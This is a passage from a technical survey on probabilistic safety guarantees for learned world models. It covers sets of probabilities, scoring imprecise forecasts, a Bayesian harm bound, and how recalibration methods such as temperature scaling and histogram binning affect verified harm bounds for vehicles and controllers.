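Without rectangularity, new information can also make a set less informative. Suppose the road is wet on two days in three, a new sensor gives one of two readings each day, and nobody knows how the readings relate to the road. The vehicle has to guess "wet" or "dry" with the lowest worst-case error rate. Before it sees the reading, the best plan is to always guess "wet", which is wrong a third of the time whatever the sensor does. After either reading, the probability of a wet road could be anything from 0 to 1, so the best worst-case choice is to toss a coin, which is wrong half the time.

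Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities*, explain the reversal with two games against an opponent who picks a distribution from the set. Always guessing "wet" is right if the opponent has to choose before the reading appears, while tossing a coin is right if the opponent can choose afterwards. A sensor whose relation to the road is fixed by its engineering resembles the first game, so a planner that mechanically updates every member of the set would discard useful knowledge.

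In *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (2014), Grünwald and Halpern group together the observations after which an updating rule gives the same set of predictions. They call the rule calibrated if conditioning the original set on each group gives that group's set of predictions. This requirement is too weak by itself, because a rule that ignores a perfect ice sensor and always allows any probability of ice from 0% to 100% is calibrated. Grünwald and Halpern therefore call a rule sharply calibrated if no other calibrated rule gives narrower sets, and they prove that ordinary updating is sharply calibrated when the set is convex (it contains all mixtures of its members) and rectangular. These definitions compare the rule with the original set, not with records, so they can show that an engineer updates correctly but not that the original set is valid.

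### Why sets are hard to score

Engineers cannot easily compare credal models because no useful proper score exists for sets of probabilities. Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, require that a forecaster who holds a set of distributions can never get a better expected score, under any member of that set, by reporting a different set. They prove that only a score that ignores the forecast meets this requirement.

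For a yes-or-no event, a forecaster who knows nothing holds every probability from 0 to 1, including 0 and 1. Reporting this vacuous set must therefore give a penalty no higher than any other report would, whether or not the event happens. But a forecaster who is sure that the probability is 3% must expect reporting 3% to give a penalty no higher than reporting the vacuous set. Both conditions can hold only if the two reports always get the same penalty. The same reasoning applies to every other report that allows a probability strictly between 0 and 1.

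Singh and colleagues describe related results, including a 2012 result by Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane that under any continuous score, either forecasters lack an incentive to be honest or more precise forecasts beat some imprecise ones.

Their way out is to involve the person who will act on the forecast. That person announces how they will combine the members of the set, and the forecaster receives a share of the resulting payoff. Honesty then never costs anything, but it may not be rewarded. A verifier who always acts on the upper end makes the same decision after a report of "5%" as after "1% to 5%", so the lower end has no effect on the score. Singh and colleagues restore the incentive by letting the decision maker draw the weights at random after the report. Suppose the forecaster holds the interval from 1% to 5% and reports a to b, and the decision maker draws λ uniformly between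 0 and 1 and acts on λb + (1 − λ)a. With the Brier score, the forecaster's expected loss from misreporting is

$$\mathbb{E}_\lambda\Big[\big(\lambda(b-0.05)+(1-\lambda)(a-0.01)\big)^2\Big]$$

which is zero only if both ends are honest. Reporting 5% alone would cost about 0.0005.

This can get a knowledgeable forecaster to reveal a set, but it does not tell an engineer whether a model's set is valid. If the true probability is a constant 3%, the same randomized score gives the valid interval of 1% to 5% an expected penalty 0.00013 above the minimum, while a model that wrongly states exactly 4% is only 0.0001 above it. The engineer would do better to test each candidate set against enough new records to catch small errors, then choose the one with the lowest harm bound among those that pass.

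### A cautious choice among theories

Bayesian statistics offers another way to build a set. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, consider a countable collection of theories, each a complete probabilistic world model with a prior probability. As records arrive, Bayes's rule updates these priors to posterior probabilities. Before each action, the system takes the highest probability of harm under any theory that is still plausible, and blocks the action if that probability exceeds a limit.

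The guarantee holds because the true theory's posterior, w, is unlikely to fall far below its prior. Each new record z multiplies 1/w by m(z)/P(z), where P(z) is the probability of z under the true theory and m(z) is the posterior-weighted average of its probabilities under all the theories. If the records come from P, the expected value of this factor is at most the sum of m(z) over all possible records, which is 1. So 1/w behaves like an e-value, and the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, w therefore never falls below δ times the prior, however long the system runs and even if the records depend on each other.

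To use this, rank the theories by posterior and keep each one that holds at least a share α of the combined probability of itself and all theories above it. If α is below δ times the prior weight of the truth, then with probability at least 1 − δ the truth is always among the theories kept, so

$$P(\text{harm}\mid\text{true theory})\ \le\ \max_{\text{theories kept}}P(\text{harm}\mid\text{theory})$$

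Bengio and colleagues also prove a version for independent records that needs no α. It uses the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and harm probability, and its bound holds once there are enough records. The theorem does not give the number required, so an engineer cannot tell whether the bound holds yet.

The drawback of the bound with α is that it is conservative. If the true theory has a prior weight of 1 in 1,000 and δ is 5%, α must be below 0.00005. Suppose the posterior gives 90% to a theory with a harm probability of 1 in 10,000, 9.9% to one with 1 in 1,000, and 0.1% to one with 20%. The posterior average harm probability is about 0.04%, but all three theories stay in the set, so the bound is 20%.

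The experiment shows the same trade-off. An agent chooses among ten actions with unknown average rewards, and the episode ends in an explosion if a reward exceeds a threshold. There are 1,024 possible reward vectors, all equally likely at first, so a 95% guarantee requires α below about 0.00005. With α near zero, the system rejected almost all actions, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α near 1, it rejected few actions and the agent often died. With intermediate values, it performed about as well as a system that used the posterior average, which has no such guarantee. For actions with a true harm probability of 50%, large values of α usually gave estimates that were too low.

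### Does the collection contain the truth?

The experiment draws the true rewards from the agent's own collection of theories, so it could not test the main condition, that the truth has a nonzero prior weight. If it has none, the guarantee no longer holds, but the posterior may look just as concentrated. For independent records, Bengio and colleagues note that the posterior then settles on the theories closest to the truth in Kullback-Leibler divergence. Suppose every theory shares the icy-road model's mistake of treating slips at different steps as independent. More trips may make the system almost certain of one of these theories, even though they all understate the probability of five slips in a row by a factor of 10,000.

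Records can refute a numerical version of the condition. If the truth has a prior weight of at least v, the prior-weighted average of all theories gives any set of records at least v times the probability that the truth gives it. A rival model from outside the collection, written down in advance, has at most a chance of δ of ever beating the truth by a factor of 1/δ. It should therefore rarely beat the average of the theories by more than 1/(vδ), which is 20,000 for a weight of 1 in 1,000 and δ of 5%. A rival that knows that ice lasts for a whole trip beats the icy-road theories by a factor of 10,000 on one icy trip of five steps and by about 1.5 on each trip without ice. One icy trip and two ordinary ones are enough to reject the claim. (The ratio, multiplied by v, is bounded by an e-value, so the engineer can check it after every trip.)

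This test cannot refute the bare claim that the weight is nonzero, because any finite lead is consistent with a small enough v. However, choosing α requires a number for v, so an engineer who relies on the guarantee has made a claim that records can contradict. Records cannot confirm that claim, because the test covers only the rivals that someone thought to write down.

Records also cannot distinguish theories that predict the same records, such as theories that differ only about states the vehicle has never visited. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory that predicts harm with one that predicts recorded harm. As long as the recording works, the two make identical predictions and the ratio of their posteriors never changes. With a small enough α, both theories stay in the set, so a system that takes the worst case over the set can avoid an action that either theory predicts will be harmful.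 A smaller α does not help if the collection omits the true theory.

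## Does correcting the probabilities afterwards preserve a safety guarantee?

If a test shows that a model's probabilities are wrong, the engineer can retrain the model or recalibrate it, which takes less work. To recalibrate, the engineer leaves the model unchanged and passes its probabilities through a correction fitted on held-out records. For example, if the vehicle braked in 5% of the situations where the model gave braking a 10% probability, the correction turns 10% into 5%. Whether a harm bound proved on the original model still holds depends on what the engineer corrects.

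### Fitting a correction

Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters. If s is the model's score for an event, the corrected probability is

$$c(s)=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-w(s-m))}$$

where w sets the steepness and m is the score that becomes 0.5. The engineer chooses the values with the best log score on the held-out records. Silva Filho and colleagues warn that applying this curve directly to probabilities that are already calibrated makes them worse, because no choice of w and m gives c(s) = s. Using the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), as the score avoids the problem, since w = 1 and m = 0 then change nothing.

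Temperature scaling has a single parameter, T. If a network computes a score z_i for each possible outcome i, the corrected probabilities are

$$q_i=\frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j\exp(z_j/T)}$$

A T above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and a T below 1 pushes them apart.

Isotonic regression assumes only that the true frequency never falls as the stated probability rises. It fits the non-decreasing function c that minimises the sum of (c(p_i) − y_i)² over the records, which is equivalent to merging neighbors as in the bin-free reliability diagram. Histogram binning sorts the records by stated probability, cuts them into B groups of equal size, and replaces every probability in a group with the group's observed frequency.

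The table applies two of these methods to the 1,000 braking forecasts, treating each stated probability as its own bin.

| Stated probability | Observed frequency | After temperature scaling (T = 0.73) | After binning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Temperature scaling lowers the ECE from 0.05 to about 0.01. Binning lowers it to zero, but only on the records used to compute the bin frequencies. Those frequencies contain sampling noise, so the true ECE after binning would be about 0.02 on average.

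Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting*, prove how large the remaining error can be. With probability at least 1 − α over the n records used for the correction, every corrected probability is within ε of the true frequency among new cases that receive it, where

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2B/\alpha)}{2(\lfloor n/B\rfloor-1)}}$$

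The only assumption is that the records and the new cases are independent draws from the same distribution. Earlier proofs needed one set of records to choose the bin boundaries and another to measure the frequencies. Gupta and Ramdas show that one set is enough if the engineer leaves the records that define the boundaries out of the averages. The records between two boundaries then behave like fresh draws from that bin. For ten bins and an error of at most 0.1 on 90% of new cases, this reduces the number of records needed from about 17,500 to 1,500.

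The guarantee is still loose for small samples. With 1,000 records, five equal bins and 90% confidence, ε is 0.11, which is more than the largest gap the correction removed. With 5,000 records and ten bins, it is 0.07. Gupta and Ramdas cite a proof that any method with a useful guarantee for every distribution can output only a limited set of distinct values, so smooth curves such as Platt scaling cannot have this kind of guarantee.

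### Correcting a distribution over a quantity

For a quantity such as stopping distance, Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, correct the whole cumulative distribution F. They compute the PIT of each held-out record and let R(p) be the share of PITs that are at most p, usually smoothed by isotonic regression. The corrected distribution is

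$$G(y)=R\big(F(y)\big)$$

In the PIT histogram, 217 of 1,000 stops exceeded the 90th percentile of the model that predicts distances half a standard deviation too short, so R(0.9) is 0.783. For a stop on wet cobbles with a predicted mean of 14 metres and a standard deviation of 2 metres, the correction turns the old 90th percentile of 16.6 metres into the 78th and raises the 90th percentile to 17.6 metres.

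Kuleshov and colleagues tested the method on eight small data sets with two kinds of model, and the calibration error fell in 14 of the 16 cases. They advise fitting R on separate records, but in these experiments they fitted it on the training data and saw no significant overfitting. The method requires independent records from the same conditions.

Graziani, Rosner and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic Recalibration of Forecasts*, point out that R averages over all past conditions and ignores the present one, so it cannot correct the model whose distances are too short on half the streets and too long on the rest. Their version multiplies the model's density at each point by the estimated PIT density at the corresponding PIT value. It improves the expected log score even when the PITs are correlated over time, but it also assumes that present forecasts are wrong in the same way as the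 archived ones.

### What happens to the proof

Correcting the one-step distributions produces a new model, which the old proof does not cover. Suppose the vehicle leaves the road if it slips three times in a row. With a slip probability of 1% at each step, the probability of this under the model is 1 in 1,000,000 for any three consecutive steps. If the correction raises 1% to 2%, the probability becomes 8 in 1,000,000. The engineer has to run the verifier again and re-estimate the distance between the new model and the world.

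A correction does not always require a new proof. If more slips can never reduce the risk of harm, a correction that only lowers the slip probability leaves the old bound valid, though looser than necessary. The verifier can also prove the bound for a range of probabilities, as with the interval models of the previous section. A proof that covers every slip probability up to 3% still holds after any correction that keeps the probability below 3%, but it gives a looser bound of 27 in 1,000,000.

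Correcting only the final harm probability leaves the rollouts unchanged and produces a number that no longer depends on the proof. Suppose 1% of rollouts end in a collision, but 2% of real rounds do, and the engineer changes the 1% to 2%. If every collision follows an emergency stop, and emergency stops occur in 1.5% of rollouts, the corrected collision probability is higher than the probability of the stop that must come before it. A policy trained in the simulator also still encounters collisions at the old rate. The 2% is an estimate from records, valid for the policy and conditions that produced them, and the engineer could have obtained it without a verifier.

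Correcting each variable separately does not fix errors in the relationship between them. In the earlier example, stopping distance and sideways drift have a correlation of 0.8, but the model treats them as independent. Both of its distributions are individually right, so R changes nothing. The model puts the probability that both variables exceed their 95th percentiles at 0.25%, but the true probability is about 2.5%. A similar problem arises with several discrete outcomes. If the engineer separately corrects the probabilities of a slip, an emergency stop and an uneventful second, they may no longer add up to one. Silva Filho and colleagues note that rescaling them to add up to one can undo the calibration.

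Rescaling a model's uncertainty leaves the shape of the tail wrong, as it did when Singh rescaled the robot simulator's uncertainty at each horizon. Suppose stopping-distance errors follow a heavy-tailed Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, but the model uses a normal distribution. The engineer can widen the normal until 68% of errors fall within one standard deviation. The model then predicts that a stop will be more than four of these standard deviations too long about once in 32,000 stops, but this actually happens about once in 116.

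Recalibration also cannot repair a model like the one for the icy road, which is already calibrated one step ahead but wrong over whole trips.

### The floor under small probabilities

If the lowest bin contains 10,000 held-out trips and no collisions, histogram binning and isotonic regression both correct the collision probability to zero. A verifier that uses this figure will prove that the vehicle never collides in those situations, although by the rule of three the trips support only an upper limit of about 3 in 10,000. No correction based on these trips can justify a harm bound of one in a million, which is 300 times lower.

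The formula from Gupta and Ramdas does not help either, because ε is an absolute error that does not shrink when the probability is small. For one bin of 10,000 trips at 95% confidence, ε is 1.4%, far looser than the bound from the rule of three. Bringing it down to one in a million would take nearly two trillion trips. For rare events, the engineer should give the verifier each bin's Clopper-Pearson upper limit instead of the corrected probability.

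Parametric curves avoid the zero, but their values for rare events are extrapolations. The temperature of 0.73 in the table came from braking forecasts between 0.1 and 0.9. If the same network gives collisions a probability of 1 in 1,000,000, applying that temperature to all outcomes lowers the collision probability to about 1 in 160 million. The network was underconfident about braking, and the curve applies the same correction to much smaller probabilities, where the records contain no data to support it. A safety engineer should treat it as an error when a correction lowers a harm probability below the limit that the counts support.

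### Predicting safety from camera images

The most direct test of recalibration with a learned world model is in *How Safe Am I Given What I See?* (Mao, Sobolewski and Ruchkin, 2024), which studies systems that a neural network steers from camera images. Its predictors use the last few images to estimate the probability that the system will be safe a given number of frames later. Some do this in one step, while others use a world model to forecast the future and a second network, the evaluator, to judge whether the forecast situation is safe. An extended version, *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025), adds newer architectures and a physical system, the Donkey Car, which is a small camera-driven racing car.

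Mao and colleagues first fit seven correction methods, including temperature scaling, histogram binning and isotonic regression, and keep the one with the lowest ECE. They then sort further held-out records into bins of equal size and use conformal prediction to derive an error bound for each bin. The table shows the 2025 results at the longest horizon for a plain convolutional network that predicts in one step, and the average error bound reported for each task.

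| Task | Safe means | Frames ahead | ECE before | ECE after | Average error bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated racing car | on the track | 180 | 0.139 | 0.009 | 0.092 |
| Simulated cart pole | pole within 6 degrees of upright | 30 | 0.739 | 0.006 | 0.041 |
| Donkey Car | in the right lane | 90 | 0.280 | 0.075 | 0.063 |

The correction lowered the ECE in 71 of 72 cases, covering eight predictors and nine combinations of task and horizon. It worked least well on the physical car, where several predictors still had an ECE above 0.1 afterwards. The direction of the effect is clear, but its exact size is doubtful because some of the reported ECEs and Brier scores are inconsistent. A Brier score cannot be smaller than the square of the ECE on the same forecasts, so an ECE of 0.739 implies a Brier score of at least 0.546. Mao and colleagues report 0.190 for that case, and several other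 pairs conflict in the same way, so the two measures probably come from different data or calculations.

In tests by Mao and colleagues, the error bounds with a 95% target contained the measured errors in 96% to 99% of cases. To compute a bound, they repeatedly draw samples from the records in one bin and compare each sample's average forecast with its share of safe outcomes. But the theorem covers only another sample from the same records. It does not cover an individual situation, because errors within a bin can cancel, and it does not cover a new controller or a new track.

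The average bound was also four times tighter for the racing car (0.022) and ten times tighter for the cart pole (0.004) in the 2024 version than in the 2025 version. The printed algorithms differ in one line, which selects an error from a ranked list. The 2024 version selects one near the middle, while the 2025 version selects one near the 95th percentile, as 95% coverage requires. This probably explains part of the difference in the bounds, although the predictors also changed. Even the 2024 averages are far too wide for a harm bound of 1 in 1,000.

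Mao and colleagues also resampled the 2024 test data until half of the situations were unsafe, so those calibration results apply to a setting with that proportion. If a forecast of 50% is right there, the right forecast on a real track where only one situation in 100 is unsafe is about 1%. Anyone who uses such a predictor has to correct for the real proportion of unsafe situations first.

In the extended version, the evaluator misclassified unsafe situations as safe only 0.4% of the time on ordinary images of the racing car. The rate was 53% on 500 of the world model's own forecast images, selected because they differed strongly from real ones. A method that adjusts the evaluator to each new image without labels reduced the 53% to 7%. So for any world model with a separate evaluator, calibrating the evaluator on real inputs does not show that it is calibrated on the inputs it receives in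 a rollout.

### Correcting the model inside a planner

Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues (2019), in *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, correct the one-step distributions, where the verifier would need the correction. Their agent collects data, trains a transition model on one part and fits the correction on the other, plans with the corrected model, acts, and repeats the process with the new data.

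They tested it on a shop's daily orders of perishable goods, using sales records for 100 products from an Ecuadorian supermarket chain. The penalty was the number of units wasted plus the number customers wanted but could not buy. Correction reduced it by 18%, from 20,506 to 16,793, though the paper's text gives 14%. Shortages nearly halved and waste more than doubled, because the uncorrected model had led the planner to order too little. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the corrected agent came close to the best known reward after about 180,000 steps, half as many as the leading method needed. The curves show the best reward so far, which can only rise, so they would hide any later collapse.

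Malik and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model gives the right value for a policy, averaged over the states the policy visits in the long run. This offers limited reassurance about safety because the value is a sum of rewards over steps. The icy-road model gets such sums right because it predicts the correct average number of slips, but harm that depends on several slips in a row is not a sum over steps. Malik and colleagues corrected each state variable separately and acknowledge that exactly correcting a joint distribution is computationally intractable.

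Nobody seems to have repeated these experiments independently. Singh's rescaling of the robot simulator is the closest later test, and its results on new episodes were mixed. Malik and colleagues may have done better partly because they refitted the correction after every trial, using data from the policy they were about to improve.

### When a correction helps

A team needs separate records for training, correcting and testing, and each retest after a failure uses up more records. The correction records should also come from the policy the operator will deploy, or be weighted to adjust for the difference between policies.

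Each group that matters for safety needs its own correction, and the verifier should allow for the error that remains after correction. With 1,000 night trips, the formula from Gupta and Ramdas guarantees, at 90% confidence, that the true emergency-stop probability is within about four percentage points of the corrected 11%, so a verifier should use 15% for night trips.

Finally, a correction stops being valid when the vehicle or its surroundings change, and correcting for the old error can make the new one worse. If new brakes stop the vehicle sooner, a correction that lengthens its predicted stopping distances only wastes time. If the brakes wear, a correction that shortens those distances is dangerous. The operator should decide in advance which changes require a new correction and a new run of the verifier.
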